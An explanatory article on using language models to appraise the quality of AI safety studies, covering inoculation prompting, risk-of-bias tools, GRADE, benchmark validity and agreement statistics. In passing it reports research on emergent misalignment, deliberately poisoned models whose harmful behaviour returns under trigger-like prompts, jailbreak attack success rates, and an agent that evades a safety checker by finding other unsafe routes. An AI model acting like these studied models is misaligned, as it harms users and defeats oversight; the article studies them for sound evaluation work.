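# How reliably language models judge the quality of AI safety studies in evidence summaries

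## What appraising a study means, and what AI safety studies look like

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and summarise research papers. Some people now use them to learn what has been found in AI safety research, which covers whether AI systems cause harm or escape human control, and how to prevent this. Some studies deserve more trust than others, so summarising a set of them includes appraising each one, which means judging how far its design and conduct justify its conclusions. A reader who leaves the whole summary to a language model also relies on it for this appraisal.

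A reader might ask a model whether inoculation prompting makes AI systems safer. The method addresses a side effect of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model to a task, which often teaches the model bad habits along with the skill. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. With inoculation prompting, developers add a short instruction to the training examples that openly asks for the bad habit, then leave the instruction out when they deploy the model. Because the instruction makes the habit unsurprising, training is less likely to change how the model behaves elsewhere.

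The model that gets this question might find three documents. *Inoculation Prompting*, a peer-reviewed paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that models trained this way showed the unwanted trait much less afterwards, in several settings. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its own experiments with the method on its research blog, noting that it can be hard to tell in advance which instruction will work and that in some cases longer training weakened the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) is a preprint, a paper posted without waiting for peer review. It confirms that inoculation prompting removes the bad behaviour on the usual test questions. The researchers then changed the prompts, and the behaviour came back when a prompt had a similar form to the inoculation instruction, even if it meant the opposite.

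The results of the three documents do not conflict, so counting two for the method and one against gives a poor answer. The preprint tested its models with a different kind of prompt. A careful answer would be that the method reduces bad behaviour on ordinary questions but can leave some that particular prompts trigger. How much remains depends on the training. Dubiński and colleagues found less of it, though not zero, when the model itself had generated the training text or when that text included written-out reasoning, and they think these conditions are closer to how Anthropic has used the method in production. To reach this answer, a model has to notice what each team measured and on which systems.

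### Where appraisal sits in an evidence synthesis

Evidence synthesis combines the findings of several studies to answer one question. A systematic review does this using a fixed, published method. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into six steps: searching for studies, screening them for relevance, extracting the data, assessing quality (appraisal), analysing the data and writing the review.

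Each step can introduce errors. A search on inoculation prompting that covered only journals and conferences would miss the preprint and the blog post. Extraction goes wrong when a result is recorded without the conditions it was measured under. For example, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares a newer variant of the method with the original. The original did better on tests that resemble the training data, and the two performed about equally on tests that do not. Recording only one of these comparisons would carry a misleading result into the later steps.

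*Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017) explains why appraisal comes before analysis. It is a chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care. Pooling many studies shrinks the margin of error around the combined estimate, but if the studies share a flaw, that estimate will be precise but wrong. Studies can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can all be flawed in the same direction.

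Research on automating reviews has concentrated on steps other than appraisal. Of the 222 articles that Harasgama and colleagues collected, 62% dealt with screening and 26% with data extraction. Only 12 measured how well a tool agreed with human researchers.

### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

Methodological quality is how well researchers designed and carried out a study. Higgins, Altman and colleagues, in *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*, call the term "not well defined" and tie it to whether the design, conduct, analysis and presentation suited the research question. A study rates well under most definitions if the researchers planned its sample size, obtained ethical approval and followed their protocol.

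Reporting quality is how completely a paper describes what the researchers did, and a well-reported study can still be badly designed. Researchers may also leave good practices out of their papers. The Cochrane chapter cites a survey of 104 researchers who had run "double-blind" trials, which hide from those involved which patients receive which treatment. In the survey, 43% replied that their data analysts had not known either, but only 3% of the corresponding articles mentioned this. The chapter's editors suspect that the replies were too favorable, but the articles don't contain enough information to check.

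Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. For example, a trial of a depression treatment runs this risk if the most depressed patients skip the final interview. Even a high-quality study can have a serious risk of bias. Surgeons cannot hide from patients whether they have had an operation, so a trial of surgery may meet every standard and patients' expectations may still influence the outcome. Cochrane's *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (2022) treats risk of bias as a property of a single result, since one trial can measure death reliably and pain badly. Its tool for randomised trials, RoB 2, has five domains and an overall rating, and a high risk in any one domain makes the overall rating high. Bias also differs from imprecision, which is random error that a larger sample reduces, because repeating a biased study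 gives the same wrong answer on average.

Certainty of evidence is confidence in a finding across all the studies behind it. Cochrane reviewers grade it using GRADE, which has four levels from high to very low. Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) defines "high" as being very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, list five reasons to lower a grade: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and publication bias, which arises when unwelcome results stay unpublished. They give the example of a review of compression stockings on long flights. Across nine studies with 2,637 passengers, stockings cut symptomless blood clots to about a tenth of the rate without them, and the reviewers graded the certainty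 of this finding as high. They also found much less leg swelling with stockings, but graded that finding as low because nobody had validated the swelling scale and the people who used it knew who wore stockings.

A language model that appraises a study usually has only the paper. It can assess reporting quality directly but has to infer the other three. People have the same problem. The Cochrane chapter criticizes many older rating scales for giving points when a trial reported how it allocated its patients, whether or not the allocation was sound.

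### The main kinds of AI safety study

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. HarmBench, for example, gives a model harmful requests. Anyone can run the same set on another model and compare the scores, which makes benchmarks the most repeatable kind of evidence in the field. A score supports claims about the kind of task in the set if the test has construct validity, meaning it measures what it is said to measure.

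In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, point out that this kind of search is good at finding failures but cannot show how common they are, because the testers keep changing what they try. The chance of success also depends on the number of tries. If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker with 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A paper can report either 1% or 63% as the "attack success rate". Ulurmak and Kurban therefore want every such study to state what counts as harmful, what access the attacker has, the number of attempts, who or what judges the answers, how much the defence hurts harmless use, and the exact version and settings of the model.

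Other researchers build a flawed model on purpose and study it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and all other dishes were harmless. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave no harmful answers to a set of general questions. When the same questions had a nautical theme, it gave some harmful answers. For example, 8.7% of its replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were harmful. Because the experimenters know which flaw they planted, they can check whether a given test finds it. But a model built this way can be quite unlike a real product. The team calls its setup small-scale and artificial, and appraisers have to decide how much that matters for the question they are trying to answer.

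Human trials most resemble medical studies. Researchers assign people at random to do a task with or without a model's help and compare the results. RoB 2 fits such a trial with little change, though hiding the assignment is hard because participants can see whether they have a chatbot. Some studies compare people with models more loosely. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared AI agents with 28 safety researchers at devising ways to fix faults in small models. The best agent method won on all seven faults that the researchers tackled. Unlike the researchers, the agents could revise their methods over many rounds, and their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues state both problems and decline to treat the result as a direct comparison, but a summary that reports only who won would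 omit these caveats.

Finally, developers publish reports on their own models, often called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers tests of several areas, including safeguards, honesty, users' wellbeing, sabotage and dangerous capabilities. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, ran to 120 pages, nearly three times the length of its predecessor, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *System Card*. These reports also mix descriptions of procedures with claims about their effects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developers filtered harmful content out of the training data and trained a second model on safety principles, whose behaviour they then merged into the main one. Whether this procedure made the model safer is a separate claim that needs a test.

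### Why these studies are hard to appraise

AI safety research has few settled conventions. Reviewers of drug trials know which questions to ask because decades of research have shown which flaws distort results. AI safety draws on machine learning, philosophy and game theory, and the founders of the planned Alignment journal expect that checks built for clinical trials would not transfer well. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single safety protocol that developers apply consistently across the leading models, so two studies of the same danger may measure different things.

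Much of the work also appears outside journals, and excluding it can remove the best criticism. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a forum post, examines seven experimental setups for the method from the opening example and describes a risk of bias. Inoculation changes the prompts that a model sees in training, so the test prompts are less familiar to an inoculated model than to an ordinary one. Bad behaviour may fall partly for that reason, and researchers who do not control for the difference can misread their results. Someone who used peer review to judge soundness would include the ICLR paper but exclude this objection to it.

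AI developers routinely test the safety of their own products, partly because outsiders often lack the necessary access. In medicine, this kind of self-testing is a warning sign, and Cochrane asks reviewers to consider how conflicts of interest may have affected a trial's design and results. Anthropic, for example, has an interest in inoculation prompting because it uses the method as well as researching it. Ulurmak and Kurban handle the problem claim by claim, accepting a system card as the authority on what tests a company ran but not as independent evidence that its model is safer than others. They also keep such reports separate from their main body of studies.

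AI models also change quickly. Dubiński and colleagues published their results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in April 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5. Anthropic's May 2025 card covers Claude Opus 4, while Chen and colleagues were already running Claude Opus 4.8. In GRADE's terms, such studies are indirect evidence because, even if they are sound, they concern a different system from the one the reader is asking about.

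### Why people delegate the task

The first reason is volume. Ulurmak and Kurban's search returned 2,734 records, and they assessed 389 studies at source or in full text. An average systematic review takes about 67 weeks, according to an estimate that Harasgama and colleagues cite. The older rating scales for medical trials took 10 to 45 minutes per study, and Cochrane wants at least two people to judge each study independently. At that pace, appraising 373 studies would take about 125 to 560 person-hours. Expert time is also expensive. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the work would cost roughly $19,000 to $84,000, not counting time spent settling disagreements. One of their AI agents cost about $4 an hour.

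Those agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to write a short paper about its method before testing it. Another copy of Claude then compared the paper with the code and rejected mismatches. In that project, a model was already checking other models' research, and no person read every paper.

### What evidence there is on the models' judgement

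No study seems to have compared language models with experts at judging the quality of a set of AI safety studies. The available evidence comes from three related areas.

The cleanest tests come from medical appraisal, where trained reviewers have rated thousands of trials with explicit tools and researchers can score a model against those ratings. Doing well on these tests shows that a model can find a procedure in a paper and match it to a question on a form, but not that it knows which flaws matter in a benchmark or a red-teaming exercise, for which no agreed form exists.

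Peer review is closer in subject to AI safety because it includes machine-learning research, and it provides plenty of data. The AAAI-26 conference, for example, gave an AI-written review to each of 22,977 submissions. But reviewers also weigh novelty and interest, which a sound paper may lack.

Tests of summaries compare a text with its sources and count what the model overstated or left out. They depend least on the field. For example, dropping "on the usual test questions" from the finding about inoculation prompting is the same kind of mistake as dropping "in mice" from a finding about a drug. But these tests usually assume the source is right, so a summary can pass them while accurately repeating the findings of a bad study.

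## Setting the criteria for judging an AI safety study

Before a language model can appraise a study, someone has to decide what it should look for. If the model is simply asked whether the study is good, the answer depends on what the reader takes "good" to mean. Suppose a team tests inoculation prompting with 500 ordinary questions, none of which resembles the inoculation instruction. Two readers who both understand the paper may disagree about whether the testing was adequate, because one is considering the number of questions and the other is considering what kind they were. They will probably agree if the question is whether any test prompt resembled the inoculation instruction.

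Using a language model can hide this problem, because the model may give the same answer to a vague question every time. Researchers often set a model to choose its most likely output, which makes its answers consistent but does not make the question clearer. Another model or a human expert may still interpret the question differently and reach a different judgement.

### What experts looked for in 445 benchmarks

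Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined whether language-model benchmarks have construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, cut these to 522. On 50 papers that the team had also sorted by hand, the model kept eight of the nine relevant papers and two irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts then read the 522 papers, dropped 77 and answered a long list of questions, called the codebook, about the remaining 445.

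The codebook treats a benchmark as a chain with four parts. The phenomenon is what the researchers want to measure, the task is what the model has to do, the metric is how they score it, and the claims are what they conclude from the scores. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Any part can fail. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from an exam that students sit without a calculator. The examiners chose easy numbers, so a good score does not predict how a model handles larger ones.

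Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but roughly half of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers found that alignment benchmarks often target contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 38% reused data from human exams or earlier benchmarks, and 12% drew their questions only from easily obtained datasets. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers often could not tell whether a small lead was more than noise. Just 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

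Bean and colleagues turned these findings into a checklist with eight headings. Benchmark designers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination (test questions leaking into a model's training data), compare models statistically, analyse the errors and justify the benchmark's validity. The researchers suggest using the checklist to assess existing benchmarks as well as to design new ones.

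Anyone who wants to give this checklist to a language model should first look at how well the experts agreed. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. Across 30 questions with fixed answers, they gave the same answer 68.1% of the time. Their average Brennan–Prediger kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but assumes guesses would be spread evenly over the options, was 0.524. The team calls this moderate consistency.

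Agreement varied widely around the average. Reviewers agreed 95% of the time (kappa 0.902) on whether scoring requires access to the model's internals, but only 32% of the time (kappa 0.146) on how closely the task resembles real use. Agreement could be low even on yes/no questions. For "Is the targeted phenomenon explicitly defined?" the kappa was 0.073, barely better than chance, probably because reviewers differed on how much explanation counts as an explicit definition. This low agreement also makes the 78% figure above less certain.

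High agreement can also be misleading when most answers are the same. Of the 454 answers recorded on access to the model's internals, 422 were the same. Two reviewers who always gave that answer would agree perfectly but miss every exception, and exceptions are often what an appraiser wants to find.

Only 8% of the benchmarks in the sample tested alignment, and the sample excluded anything that companies had released without peer review, including system cards. But the questions apply to benchmarks on any subject, and those about definitions matter even more for safety, where people disagree about what the terms mean.

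### Recording a result with its conditions

To compare 373 studies that used different tests, Ulurmak and Kurban recorded each benchmark score with the version of the dataset and the way the researchers ran the benchmark. They recorded each attack's success rate with details such as the target model, the judge and the number of attempts. When a paper lacked these details, they kept only a narrower claim in words. Under this rule, a 40% success rate with no stated number of attempts could support the claim that the attack sometimes worked on that model, but a reviewer should not compare the figure with rates from other papers.

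The rule also prevents anyone from calculating the success rate after a hundred attempts from the rate for one. The usual formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but one attempt may influence the next. Ulurmak and Kurban treat the risk from repeated attempts as unknown unless the researchers measured it or stated the assumptions needed to estimate it.

Under these criteria, a high citation count is not evidence of quality, and a high success rate is not stronger evidence than a low one if the judge or the number of attempts is unclear. Weighing several studies means checking whether they found the same problem under comparable conditions and which differences in method could explain a disagreement, rather than counting the studies for and against a claim.

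Most of this suits a language model, since it can find details such as the judge's name or the number of attempts by searching the text. Ulurmak and Kurban's overall confidence labels would be harder for a model to assign. A study could earn high confidence through either peer-reviewed methods or sufficiently detailed reporting, so a badly designed study might qualify if it was well described. Ulurmak and Kurban describe the labels as aids to comparison, not formal grades of certainty.

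### Adapting GRADE to AI safety

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) attempted to formally grade 38 studies of how to specify, check and enforce safety rules for AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. They decided that RoB 2 did not fit, because most of the studies describe tools or survey a field and are not randomised experiments. They judged each study on its construct validity, whether it had adequate controls and baselines, how far its results generalise and whether it reported failures. They rated six studies at low risk of bias, 14 at moderate risk and 12 at high risk. The other six made no falsifiable claims.

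They then graded the certainty of nine main claims. In place of GRADE's general reasons for lowering a grade, they wrote triggers that fit this literature:

- Study limitations: the researchers released no code or test setup, tested only one family of models, or gave no measure of variation between runs.
- Inconsistency: independent studies of the same claim reached conflicting results.
- Indirectness: the tests took place in a simulated or narrow setting that differs materially from real use.
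- Imprecision: only one study supports the claim, it used too few tasks, or it gave no confidence interval.

Each trigger lowers the grade by one level. One study in the review tested a safety checker that blocked up to 94% of an agent's unsafe actions. In most settings the agent still finished fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly, because it found other unsafe routes. The claim started at high and lost one level for study limitations, because the study used a single setup and gave no confidence interval. It lost a second level because all the tests involved one kind of customer-service transaction, and a third because no one had repeated the study. Its final grade was very low, the lowest on the scale. Seven of the nine claims received that grade, and the other two were moderate.

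GRADE normally starts evidence from non-randomised studies at low. Dantas and colleagues start at high, arguing that a benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring is closer to a controlled study. They tell readers who prefer the stricter start to read every grade one level lower, but low is two levels below high. Starting at low would move the two moderate claims down to very low, giving all nine claims the same grade.

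The triggers are more useful to a language model than the words "study limitations" alone, but some are easier to check than others. It is easy to see whether the researchers gave a confidence interval, but deciding whether a setting differs "materially" from real use takes judgement, as does setting the minimum number of tasks. A missing confidence interval can also set off two triggers, study limitations and imprecision, and so lower a claim by two levels for one omission.

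Another problem is that one author screened the papers, and no second person repeated the data extraction or the risk-of-bias ratings. In September 2026, three authors, including the original reviewer, independently screened the titles and abstracts of 37 records from a repeated search. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.81 for three raters), but all three rejected three papers that were already in the review, so the original reviewer had reversed three earlier decisions. The eligibility criterion in question, whether a paper concerned AI agents that produce multi-step plans, seems fairly concrete. Judgements about bias are much harder, and without a second set of ratings, nobody knows how often they would change in the same way.

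### Complete reporting and rigour

A benchmark's documentation is easier to check than its design, but good documentation does not guarantee a good design. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, gives each benchmark a completeness score. The score is the share of 28 documentation items, such as the benchmark's goals, intended uses and known limitations, that someone has filled in.

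The median score was 10.7%. The results were not much better documented, and 96.5% lacked at least one setting that another team would need to rerun the test. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the model's developer and outsiders had reported results. The outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

Reuel and colleagues describe the completeness score as a measure of "adequacy not rigor", and they give no grades or pass marks. A team could fill in all 28 items for a benchmark that took its questions from the calculator-free exam, and the benchmark's scores would still mislead anyone interested in larger numbers. Missing documentation is a reason to withhold judgement, not evidence that the design was bad.

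### Rewording the questions

The clearest evidence that wording affects a model's judgements comes from psychology and education. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) uses GRoLTS, a checklist of 21 yes/no items for studies that sort people into groups by how something changes over time. For example, a study might separate trauma survivors who recover quickly from those whose symptoms persist. The number of yes answers measures reporting quality.

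The team gave the checklist to five models released in 2024 or 2025: GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Magistral Small and two versions of Qwen3. Stronger models have been released since. For each item, a program selected the ten passages of the paper most relevant to the question. The model then had to give its reasoning, quote its evidence and answer yes or no, choosing no if the information was missing or unclear. The team compared the answers with expert ratings of 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

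Average accuracy ranged from about 0.10 on one item to nearly 1.0 on others. Tossing a coin would give about 0.50, so an accuracy of 0.10 means that the language models consistently applied a different criterion from the experts. The item concerned whether the researchers had included plots "for each model", meaning each statistical model they had tried. The language models answered yes if they found one plot, but the experts required a plot for every statistical model, which few papers had, so they usually answered no.

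With advice from eight experts, the team rewrote the checklist using four rules:

- Replace vague terms with something a reader can observe. The models had accepted basic descriptive statistics as "information about the distribution" of the data, while the experts wanted tests of statistical assumptions, so the new item names such tests.
- Split questions that combine two. One item had covered both the number of models the researchers fitted and whether these included a model with a single group.
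- Remove "if–then" conditions. An item that applied only if classifying people was the goal became a plain question about whether the paper reports the relevant statistic.
- Ask only about information that authors can reasonably be expected to put in the text.

The new checklist had 19 items, after four deletions and two splits. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring items was now about 0.40 to 0.60. On the PTSD studies, Cohen's kappa between the models and the experts rose for every model, from a range of 0.31 to 0.52 to a range of 0.42 to 0.73.

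Some of this gain came from deleting hard questions, including the one about plots. The team also used disagreements on the PTSD studies to decide what to rewrite, then matched the experts' old answers to the new items instead of asking the experts again. The new checklist reached kappas of 0.41 to 0.72 on 69 studies of school achievement and teenage delinquency, which is encouraging, but there are no scores for the old checklist on those studies for comparison. The rewriting was also incomplete. One new item still begins with "If", and another still covers "all models tested".

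The researchers also tested whether the models ranked the studies from best to worst reported in the same order as the experts. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On the PTSD studies, the correlation rose by 0.06 to 0.14 for four of the five models. It fell from 0.63 to 0.41 for GPT-5 mini, even though that model agreed with the experts best on individual items. This can happen because a study's rank depends on its total score, so a few errors concentrated in certain studies can change the order more than many errors spread evenly.

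Items on which models and experts agreed well gave a better ordering, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.93, while some of the items with the least agreement gave correlations near zero or negative. The researchers suggest leaving well-specified items to models and the rest to people. This division of work is sensible, but dropping the hard items would be a mistake. For example, plots of every model let readers see whether a study's researchers picked a convenient one, and an easy item, such as whether the study names its software, can't replace that check.

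We should not expect these kappas to carry over to AI safety, where there are no expert ratings to compare with. The wording rules are more likely to carry over, because "for each model" would be just as ambiguous in a paper about jailbreaks.

### RoB 2 on a trial with laboratory novices

RoB 2 already applies some of these ideas. Cochrane divided the tool into fixed domains, based on evidence and theory about how bias can enter the result of a randomised trial. Reviewers answer factual "signalling questions" in each domain, and an algorithm turns their answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

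*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a good AI safety study to try the criteria on. It tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The table applies the five domains to that outcome, using only facts about how the researchers ran the trial.

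| Domain | What the appraiser checks | Design facts | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | Whether anyone could predict or influence who got the models | An independent statistician assigned the groups with a public source of random numbers. Staff could not see the list, and the groups were similar at the start. | Low risk |
| Deviations from the intended interventions | Whether people departed from their assigned condition because they knew what it was | Participants knew their group. Four people in the internet group reported some use of AI tools, in at most a quarter of sessions. | Some concerns |
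| Missing outcome data | Whether dropouts could have changed the comparison | 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 with the models and 12 without. The researchers counted them as not completing. | Low risk |
| Measurement of the outcome | Whether knowing the group could have influenced the scoring | Assessors did not know the groups. Coordinators mixed coded samples from both before assessment. | Low risk |
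| Selection of the reported result | Whether the researchers could have chosen a result after seeing the data | They registered the trial before it began and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They changed one success threshold after the trial, but also before learning this. | Low risk |

The overall rating is "some concerns" because one domain raises some concerns and none is at high risk. Two of the judgements are open to argument. Four people's occasional use of AI is a small departure that a reviewer could reasonably ignore, especially since Hong and colleagues found that leaving these people out changed none of their conclusions. The threshold for virus production, part of the main outcome, was lowered late to a fifth of its original value. The researchers could not have known which group this would favour, which is the risk this domain covers, though a strict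 reviewer might object to any late change.

RoB 2 does not cover some of what a safety reader needs to know. It has no domain for construct validity. The participants did separate, simplified tasks with equipment that the researchers had already set up, so the trial may not show whether someone could do the whole job alone. RoB 2 also has no domain for funding. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted it on the design, but it had no authority over the design.

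### Yes/no items for an adversarial-testing benchmark

Suppose a team tests five models on 200 harmful requests, rewriting each request up to ten times to get past a model's safeguards. Another language model judges whether each answer is harmful, and the team publishes the attack success rate for each model.

The randomisation domain does not apply, because the team chose the models and did not assign participants to groups. Comparability depends on whether every model faced the same requests under the same conditions. The domain on deviations does not apply either, since it concerns people who change their behaviour because they know their group. The closest equivalent is a team that tries harder against some models than others, perhaps by rewriting requests more often.

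The other three domains still work with different wording. Outcome data go missing when a service returns an error or the judge gives an answer the team's program cannot read, and leaving these cases out can raise or lower the score. The measurement domain now concerns the judge. Selective reporting is probably a bigger danger than in a drug trial, because the team can try many attacks and publish the most impressive. Registration, the usual protection, seems rare. In the collection by Reuel and colleagues, the field for a link to a registered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Construct validity, which Bean and colleagues found to be weak throughout their sample, has to be added as a domain.

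Five items could cover these points:

1. Do the researchers give a written rule for deciding whether an answer is harmful?
2. Do the researchers state one maximum number of attempts that applied to all the models they tested?
3. Did at least two people independently rate a sample of the models' answers?
4. Do the researchers state how many answers they left out of the score, even if the number is zero?
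5. Do the researchers link to a dated plan, written before testing began, that names the main score?

Each item has an answer that a reader can point to in the text. The second concerns a single stated limit because, as the plots in GRoLTS showed, a language model may find the number for one model and assume that it covers the rest. The third has no condition such as "if the judge was a language model", so it applies whoever the judge was. The fourth includes the words "even if the number is zero" so that an unreported number counts as a no and a reader doesn't assume that nothing is missing.

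A "no" should mean only that the paper does not show the practice, since researchers may follow good practices without reporting them, as the survey of double-blind trials suggested. A paper can get a "yes" on the first item with a rule that counts every answer except a refusal as harmful, even though that rule would count useless answers as successful attacks. A "yes" on the third item shows that people checked some of the answers, but not that they agreed with the judge. Adding the five yes-or-no answers into a score would treat a missing plan and a missing definition of harm as equally serious, which they may not be.

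A review team can test items like these before relying on them, as Cochrane suggests for RoB 2, by having everyone assess results from about three studies and then discuss how to answer each question. A language model can do the same exercise. When its answer differs from the team's, the team should read the passage it quoted before changing the item, because the model may be wrong. Rewording an item until the model's answer matches can defeat the item's purpose.

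People should answer at least one open question themselves: whether the 200 requests and the rule for judging them represent the harm that the researchers describe. Bean and colleagues' reviewers agreed less than a third of the time on a similar question, about resemblance to real use. A team that asks a model the question about harm should also have two people answer it separately and record their reasons.

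## Measuring how well a model agrees with human appraisers

Once a review team has settled its criteria, it can have a model and human appraisers judge the same studies. The team then measures how often the model's judgements match the human ones, which serve as the reference standard. The model's apparent reliability depends on which statistic the team reports and how good the human judgements are.

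### The formulas

In the simplest case, the humans and the model each label every study as flawed or sound. That sorts the studies into four groups:

- *a*: studies that both flag as flawed
- *b*: studies that only the model flags
- *c*: studies that only the humans flag
- *d*: studies that both pass as sound

With *N* studies in total, raw agreement is the share that get the same label from both:

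*p* = (*a* + *d*) / *N*

Some of this agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, *e*, and divides by the most that could be left over:

kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

To find *e*, multiply the share of studies the model flags by the share the humans flag, do the same with the shares they pass, and add the two products:

*e* = (*a* + *b*)/*N* × (*a* + *c*)/*N* + (*c* + *d*)/*N* × (*b* + *d*)/*N*

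The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative. It uses the same formula as kappa but a different *e*, where *q* is the average of the two shares flagged:

*e* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Sensitivity and specificity treat the humans as correct and look at flawed and sound studies separately:

sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *c*)

specificity = *d* / (*b* + *d*)

### Two models with 90% agreement

Suppose humans rate 10 of 100 studies as flawed. Model A rates none as flawed. Model B rates 12 as flawed, including 6 of the humans' 10.

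| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag (*a*) | 0 | 6 |
| Only the model flags (*b*) | 0 | 6 |
| Only the humans flag (*c*) | 10 | 4 |
| Both pass (*d*) | 90 | 84 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 60% |
| Specificity | 100% | 93% |

Model A answers "sound" for every study, so it agrees with the humans on the 90 studies they judged sound. Its observed and expected agreement are both 0.90, so its kappa is 0. For Model B, expected agreement is 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49.

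For AC1, *q* is 0.05 for Model A and 0.11 for Model B, so *e* is about 0.095 and 0.196. The resulting scores put Model A, which never finds a flaw, slightly ahead of Model B, which finds most of them. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) explain why in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. When two raters flag equally often, AC1 subtracts the rate at which they would be expected to disagree by chance, whereas kappa subtracts the rate at which they would be expected to agree by chance. If nearly every study gets the same label, chance disagreement is rare and AC1 subtracts very little. A third model that flagged ten studies at random would catch one flawed study on average, and would typically have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78.

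Real raters can also agree on most cases and still get a low kappa. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, studied pairs of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders. For one disorder, one clinician diagnosed one of ten patients and the other diagnosed none, which gives 90% agreement, a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89. They attributed the zero to a flaw in kappa and judged AC1 the better measure.

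Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, go further and suggest always using AC1. Three evaluators in their study sorted 57 trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Raw agreement was 0.84, kappa 0.04 and AC1 0.88. But one evaluator put no trials in the community category, while the others put four and six there. Either that evaluator missed every community trial or the other two were mistaken, and the AC1 of 0.88 does not reveal the problem.

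AC1 makes more sense for testing whether a diagnosis is repeatable, where a single disagreement about a rare condition seems a poor reason to call raters unreliable. It is the wrong main figure to report for appraisal because, when flawed studies are rare, it barely changes even if a model misses all of them.

Kappa's weakness is that it depends on how common flaws are. With the same sensitivity and specificity, Model B would have a kappa of 0.53 if half the studies were flawed, but 0.22 if only 2% were. Geijer and colleagues therefore warn against comparing kappas between studies and recommend reporting at least two measures. The simplest safeguard is to publish the four counts, from which a reader can calculate any of these measures.

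In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) compared the February 2025 version of GPT-4o with Cochrane reviewers on 75 trials and found 50.7% agreement on the overall rating of low, unclear or high risk. Their published counts are more informative than this overall figure. Of the 53 trials that the reviewers rated high risk, the model rated 28 high, a sensitivity of 53%, and 12 low. It rated only 2 of the other 22 trials high, a specificity of 91%. The model's high ratings therefore usually matched the reviewers' ratings, but it missed almost half of the trials they considered high risk.

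### How much human appraisers disagree

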